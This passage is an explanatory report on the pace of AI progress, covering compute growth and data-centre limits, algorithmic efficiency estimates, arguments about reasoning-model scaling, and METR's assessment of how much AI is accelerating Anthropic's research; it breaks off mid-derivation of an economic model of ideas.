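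If the world's stock of compute grows about threefold a year, a company whose compute grows faster must be taking a larger share. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts into H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed:

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Estimated H100 equivalents |
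|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,700,000 |

Electrical power tripled annually and newer chips did more per watt, so compute roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI still had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs other companies' models and systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements.

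The leading developers can keep growing by taking compute from other uses, but only for a few years. If two companies together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. If the world's compute instead multiplies by 2.6 each year, its more recent rate, their share reaches 80% in a little over three years, or early 2029 for a start at the end of 2025.

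Past that point, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as total compute. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has by then sharply accelerated economic growth. The largest buyers' budgets are already stretched. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The leading developers show no sign yet of holding back. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

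An earlier Epoch AI study, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and found, according to Epoch AI (2026), that each bottleneck could probably be overcome. The two findings are compatible, because the study examined what continuing the trend would require, and that includes investment that only very profitable AI would attract. Progress would not stop if that investment failed to arrive. If companies held spending constant, they would still add chips every year, and each dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power than the year before, so the total stock would keep growing, though at a falling percentage rate.

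### Chips, power and buildings

An AI data centre can't operate without chips, electricity, cooling and a building. Two data centres show how much it matters which of these is scarce. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, which has abundant energy. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has more computing power than any other site in the world. The first three rows below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026), and the last two are derived from those three.

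| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Capital cost per H100 equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger because it uses 5.6 times as much electricity and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

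The Horinger figures are rough. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units on satellite photographs, estimated how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips would have been available to fill the buildings. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists a slightly larger Chinese site, also in Inner Mongolia, at 123,000, but neither this site nor the uncertainty about Horinger changes the picture much.

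More electricity would not close the gap. If Huawei gave Horinger as much power as Colossus 2 and kept using Ascend 910C chips, Horinger would reach about 450,000 H100 equivalents, only 40% of Colossus 2's capacity. That would take nearly 600,000 chips, about two-thirds of the estimated 907,000 Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

Those chips are scarce largely because American export controls restrict China's access to another complement, high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers right beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against Nvidia's 23 million. Half of Huawei's chips use a slower kind of memory instead. Another 430,000 are an older model made with parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

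This memory is now Huawei's scarcest input, but when Chinese factories make more of it, Huawei will still lag because its manufacturers cannot make circuits as dense as Nvidia's. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia an advantage of about 100-fold in total computing power. If Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, its output would still be around 1% of Nvidia's.

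Electricity is the tighter constraint in the United States, where Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with the growth of AI data centres. SpaceX got round this at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Builders cleared the land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 processors were running by October.

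Such methods have worked so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in America, too, the record depends on more than electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana has 1,037 megawatts of electrical capacity, more than Colossus 2, but its chips provide less computing power.

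If the Agency's forecast is right, most future growth in compute will have to come from better chips. Doubling AI data centres' power use by 2030 means growth of less than 20% a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5 times a year, performance per watt would have to roughly double every year. Nvidia says that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, which would cover about two years of the required improvement. But a manufacturer's headline comparison doesn't measure average performance in use, and the next generation would have to deliver a similar gain.

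### Getting more from the same computing power

Researchers measure progress in training methods by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same level of performance in different years. If it took 100 units in 2020 and 25 in 2022, training became four times as efficient, doubling in efficiency each year. Models rarely get exactly the same score, so researchers fit a formula to data from many models.

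Anson Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law like DeepMind's and let each parameter and training token count for more every year, at rates fitted to the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which gives the factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8 a year.

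Their formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the main inventions of the period from a small modern model to measure how much efficiency each had contributed. Together, these inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10. From the literature, they estimated that the inventions they did not test added less than another factor of 10. The combined gain is therefore less than a factor of 100, whereas the earlier estimate implied a factor of 22,000 for the same years.

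They found most of the missing gain by training at several sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. In such a case the efficiency gain follows a formula like this:

gain = k × C^q

C is the training compute, k is a constant, and q is above zero when the new design improves faster with scale than the old one. If q were 0.25, for example, every 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the gain by 10. An experiment on a small model would miss nearly all of the gain at large scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

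Patel and Han's 2026 experiments fit this pattern. They found that small models became 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025 through better data, and 3.7 times through better designs. If these factors multiply, the combined gain is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. The comparison with 2.8 is loose because they measured performance with benchmarks rather than loss.

If this is right, compute accounts for more than 61% of the gains, because some of what looked like better methods came from larger training runs. Slower growth in compute would then slow the measured progress in methods too. The average rate would also be a less reliable guide to the future. A steady 2.8 times a year suggests many small improvements that researchers can count on, whereas Gundlach's account includes one enormous step, and nobody can predict when the next will come.

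Efficiency gains after training show up in prices, where estimates differ even more widely. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. It considers this faster than for any earlier transformative technology. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much smaller decline, using 21,024 posted prices. The price of a given model fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about half each year.

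Part of the difference is probably due to method. Tracking the price of a milestone means following the cheapest model that reaches it, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The index is also sensitive to how it adjusts for quality. When Zhu left out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds the size of the estimate itself. An economist could therefore reach very different conclusions about the pace of AI progress from the same price lists. Zhu's other main result is that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell.

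### The case that reasoning models were a one-time gain

That result bears on the strongest argument for expecting a slowdown, which is that developers can't keep increasing the compute used for reasoning as fast as they have. The acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which introduced two new uses of compute, reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Both started from almost nothing, so developers could increase them far faster than their total computing power. Once either use takes up a large part of that total, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

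An invented example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a company's training compute quadruples every year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it and grows tenfold every six months. Reinforcement learning's share reaches 5% after six months and 25% after a year. Another six months at that rate would take more than the company's total training compute. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can at best quadruple each year, down from a hundredfold. If capability rises with the logarithm of this compute, the yearly gain from scaling it up drops by 70%.

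Toby Ord has made the case in most detail, in a series of essays summarised in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). Ord concludes that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. A company has to pay for that time on every question. Companies could afford to go from no thinking to a minute of it, but the world does not have enough chips to go to ten minutes and then a hundred for ordinary use. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars per hour of work, about as much as a human software engineer.

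Training is a fixed cost that a company can spread over all its users, which is an argument for more reinforcement learning. But Ord argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model very little for the compute it uses, perhaps a millionth as much as pretraining would with the same compute. The model has to write out a whole attempt, often hundreds of pages long, and then learns only whether the answer was right.

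Information theory shows where so large a factor can come from. If a model succeeds with probability p, the verdict on one attempt carries on average this much information:

information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it solves the problem one time in a hundred. In pretraining, every token carries information. A loss of 0.9, typical of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, corresponds to 1.3 bits per token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields no more than 1 bit, while pretraining on the same amount of text offers about 13,000. For attempts of a million tokens, pretraining offers over a million times as much information. The gap grows as models take on longer tasks, because each attempt takes more compute but still produces only one pass-or-fail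 result.

Counting bits exaggerates the problem. Most of the information in ordinary text concerns wording and incidental facts, whereas the verdict on a proof carries few bits but concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve. The large gains from o1 and o3 came from this kind of signal. The calculation does support Ord's narrower point that the available chips are far too few for another thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning, which a repeat of those gains might need.

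Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to the part about thinking time. He pointed out that the cost of running a model can rise because it does bigger jobs or because it needs more computation for the same job. Suppose a model costs $5 to run on a job for which a programmer would charge $100. If its successor costs $50 to run on a $1,000 job, the bill is ten times higher but still 5% of the programmer's fee. Costs can keep rising this way because the work is worth more. If the successor instead costs $50 to run on the original $100 job, the developer has bought performance in a way that soon becomes uneconomic.

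The distinction is sound, and it makes rising costs per task weaker evidence that a limit is near. How much it weakens Ord's case depends on what models cost relative to people on tasks of the same length. Zhu found that the price per completed task levelled off while the models improved, which counts slightly against Ord's version. Buyers were spending the savings from cheaper tokens on more thinking, which can continue as long as tokens keep getting cheaper. But thinking time now has to grow roughly in line with capacity, much more slowly than in the first year of reasoning models.

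Wiblin is not sure that the argument holds, because AI companies have faced diminishing returns before. They scaled up pretraining, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. Each ran into its limit, but the overall trend continued because there was always something else to scale. When he recorded this in January 2026, he said the fundamental unknown was whether they would find something else to scale again.

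OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, which suggests that they did, through the older method of pretraining. If the METR researchers are right that more of this year's gains came from better prediction, the rapid gains from reasoning may well have slowed as Ord expected while pretraining made up the difference. Ord's argument could then be correct about reinforcement learning and still lead to the wrong forecast for AI as a whole.

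### Slowdown forecasts so far

METR's time horizons had been doubling every three and a half months. One forecast from early 2026 was that growth would begin to slow that year, as reinforcement learning became a sizeable part of compute spending, and that the doubling time would return to its earlier seven months by 2027 at the latest.

The forecast has not held up well so far, though it still has a year to run. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours, between the 24 hours expected from the old trend and the 48 expected from the faster one. A gradual slowdown would also produce a figure in that range, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so these two models cannot show whether the forecast is right. METR's fitted doubling time of 3.6 months is better evidence, and it has barely changed.

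The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't support the forecast either. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend from early September gives about 168 for early November, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it. A slowdown should produce models below the trend, though a single record above it can be a fluke, as the spring jump on Anthropic's own index may have been.

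Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 and later compared the predictions with what happened. On average, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, gave it 2.3%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks. The predictions for task length by Cotra and by Kwa and colleagues were too low as well.

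A more recent case came in 2025, when forecasters on Metaculus pushed back their expected date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin attributes this largely to the limits on thinking time and reinforcement learning. The models of 2026 then kept up the earlier pace of progress, which many people had stopped expecting.

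Predictions about usefulness, by contrast, have been too optimistic. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but by the end of the year it mostly had not. *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines by one to two years after accounting for improvements to AI getting harder to find. A good record on one kind of question is therefore a weak reason to trust a forecaster on the other.

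The forecast of a return to seven-month doublings will be easier to judge at the end of 2027. Starting from Astra's 40 hours, doubling every seven months would give about 195 hours by then, or five working weeks. Doubling every 3.6 months would give around 870 hours, or more than five working months, though METR could measure that only if it can still find enough tasks of that length.

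## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Finding better training methods takes researchers' time as well as chips, and AI now does part of that work. If AI makes researchers much faster, a company can keep improving its models at the same pace even when its computing power grows more slowly. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output, is hard to measure because nobody can see what the same researchers would have achieved without AI.

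### Timing programmers with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing the tasks on which people can use AI. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced programmers who worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The quality of AI's code at the time may be part of the reason. When METR had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

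METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

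The new results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

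Leaving out one such task can hide the whole effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total by 28%, from 65 hours to 47. If the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no speedup. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, since they often worked on something else while they waited.

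METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study. Random assignment is rigorous, but these trials are a poor guide to AI companies in late 2026 because the programmers were not AI researchers and their tools predated all the models behind this year's gains.

### What staff say about their own speed

The programmers in the first trial believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down, so people can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

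People who use AI tools can also be right about their speed and still give a misleading answer about how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed such people and asked separately about speed and value, meaning what a person's team or managers would find useful. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The speed-up is tenfold, but if the researcher would otherwise have made only the one chart that mattered, the gain in value is small. Comparing times can also understate the gain, because it can miss the benefit of doing more valuable tasks.

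Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based this on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field of research.

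That survey supported the view that AI was not yet doing much. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview two months later, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which suggested the opposite. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a precise definition of such a gain, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in return for every technical employee working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

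By October the reported figure was even higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that staff voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, it does not mean the models improve 12 times as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

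### What the companies count

AI companies also publish counts of what their researchers and agents do. OpenAI sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts the cost of running agents as an input. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. In its November report, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen gives up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. If the two medians use the same price basis, median spending roughly quadrupled between the reports. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double.

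OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Jungco (2026) warns in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* against reading this as three extra researchers per person, and The Rundown AI explains that the ratio measures how long agents run. An agent that spends eight hours watching a training run or working on an idea that fails still adds to the total. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

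OpenAI's output measures are lines of code changed, the number of experiments and an internal version of the ECI. In mid-August, researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting. They may have been learning faster, or testing ideas they would once have rejected as not worth the effort. Only the ECI measures whether the models got better. On the public ECI, GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the existing trend in September, although a model released that month could not have benefited much from the agents in use in August.

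Anthropic's counts have risen even faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a securities filing, the company reported a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). If the two figures share a baseline, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, while no measure of capability changed nearly as much. Some of the extra code may also be poor. METR's *Notes* reports a March finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

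The share of research that AI leads is a more relevant measure. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the percentages could be well off, though a steady bias in the ratings would distort the increase less.

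How much AI speeds up research also depends on how fast people do the rest of the work. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would therefore require AI to also speed up much of the other 74%, where people lead and AI helps.

### What eight times as much code implies

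Code counts can still provide some evidence about uplift if an economic model connects the two. Thomas Kwa tried this in a July note for METR (2026), using Anthropic's eightfold figure. He assumed that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, that they divide their time sensibly between code and everything else, and that all the code they write has a purpose.

The result depends on how easily more code can make up for less of the other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (the same Greek letter as the function in the ECI, but a different quantity). At σ = 0, code is useless without a fixed amount of other work, and higher values mean that researchers can replace one with the other more easily. If AI makes coding g times as fast, a standard model of this kind gives:

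growth in code = 2g^σ / (1 + g^(σ−1))

researcher uplift = ((1 + g^(σ−1)) / 2)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the second formula becomes the square root of g. Setting the growth in code to eight gives these results:

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

If other work limits researchers strongly, as in the first row, they shift time away from coding, so code grows eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster. If code replaces other work easily, as in the last row, a smaller speed-up is enough because researchers choose to write more code. The uplift is nearly the same in all three rows. At σ = 0, code could at most double, however fast coding became, so in this model an eightfold rise rules out a strict bottleneck.

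The conclusion that uplift exceeds two depends on how much of the code is useful. If half of Anthropic's code were padding or served ideas not worth testing, useful code would have grown fourfold and the uplift would be about two. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The model also covers individual researchers, whose output can double without the company's AI improving twice as fast.

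### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

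METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Way of estimating | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
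| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes partly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 times the earlier rate, progress would have barely sped up.

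The figure of 1.4 is doubtful for a different reason. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and its own record could then be the better guide. There is some evidence that Anthropic started behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored 8.5 AECI points below OpenAI's o3, which came out two months later. Some of Anthropic's progress since then was therefore catching up to a level that a competitor had already reached.

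METR, which had Anthropic's own figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration over the year as a whole. A single large model could still have produced part of the spring jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered unusually high compute as an explanation for the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but lacked reliable estimates for recent models.

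METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, AI would have added 80% to the earlier pace, and without it the pace would be only 1.2 times what it was. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI would have added about a third to the earlier pace. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program.

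These accounts mostly concern AI that helps people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers had seen "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes both findings. METR also found no clear bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop the pace from rising over the next year. The parts that Anthropic removed include METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

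### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in training methods and important measurements taken before a model is finished. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capability work.

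METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, and it said where they relied on removed evidence. Its case is therefore probably stronger than the AECI figures alone suggest, but readers have to trust METR on this. METR disclosed some facts that help them judge how far to do so. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

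Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and notes that OpenAI has published much more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them as commercially necessary. Both views can be right, because the details would help regulators as well as competitors.

The assessment is also limited to one company, and its scores come from tasks with clear answers, on many of which the best models already score close to the maximum. Doubling the rate of progress on those tasks may not mean doubling it on messier work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not have the unreleased models themselves.

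### Models that only the company has

METR's estimate depends on models that Anthropic had not released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these recent internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone allow, in which progress jumped at Mythos Preview but had much the same slope before and after it. Including the internal models also raises the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a recent Claude Haiku model.

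Leaving out internal models can bias the estimate if the delay between building a model and releasing it changes. If the delay is always two months, public releases show the right pace of progress, two months late. If it grows from one month to three over a year, that year's releases cover only ten months of internal progress, and the pace looks a sixth slower than it is. A company that starts holding models back for longer, because it is more worried about safety or wants to keep its best models for its own research, will therefore seem to be slowing down even when it is not.

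Mixing released and unreleased models can cause the opposite error. If an analyst dates old models by their public release and new ones by their first internal use, the new ones appear too early relative to the old ones, and the slope comes out too steep. METR's main safeguard was to date both kinds of model by when most of Anthropic's employees could first use them.

Some of the internal points add less information than independent points would. In a November comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of them share a date with a public model and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points differently. They may be versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. dprkay also finds that the data fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That would still be an acceleration, but the long-term pace would be lower than METR's central estimate.

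### The August risk report

Three months earlier, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in such assessments because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July sets two conditions. First, AI capability must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research.

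METR also read the private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also described a factor above two as plausible in that version. From Anthropic's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader could also take it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

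In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The estimate was too close to the threshold, and the measurements too uncertain, to show whether they had. The public wording obscured how close the models were to the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might imminently meet the condition that AI dramatically speeds up progress, while Cotra thought it already had.

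### Surprise and doubt

A doubling of overall progress implies an even larger uplift for each researcher, because computing power limits how quickly researchers can test their ideas. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, called its result the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also found the speed-up much larger than he had expected. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, was surprised mainly that so many others were surprised. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5.

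The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the same data, which is that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the ECI scores by company. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and came with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the best scores in the industry should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times.

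This objection is strong because nobody credits the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time, so a company's pace can evidently double without them. The objection also fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. But METR distinguishes between what started the acceleration and what sustains it a year later, and mostly attributes the second to AI. A late start with reinforcement learning would explain the higher slope equally well unless data from inside the company show otherwise. METR saw such data, but Anthropic removed the reasons METR gave for its judgement.

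Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that AI progress has sped up, but does not attribute this to AI, must conclude that something else has made AI research more productive. If nostalgebraist is right, that something was reinforcement learning, and Anthropic can benefit from catching up with OpenAI only once.

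## What AI research needs in order to keep its speed

Even if researchers work faster, AI progress will stay fast only if they also have chips to test their ideas on and a supply of good ideas that nobody has used yet. These three inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute. The strength of these limits determines whether AI's help with research produces a temporary boost, a lasting one or runaway growth.

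### More researchers for the same growth

The best evidence that good ideas run short comes from older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of a technology with the effort behind it:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Its best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, which is growth of about 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. Transistor counts don't reveal this decline because the industry kept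 adding researchers.

### The equation for new ideas

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the standard economic model of ideas to AI:

dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of training methods, so doubling A halves the compute needed to train a given model. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

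growth rate of A = δ × E^λ / A^β

If experiment compute stays constant, A^β keeps rising and growth slows. If experiment compute grows, growth in A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives:

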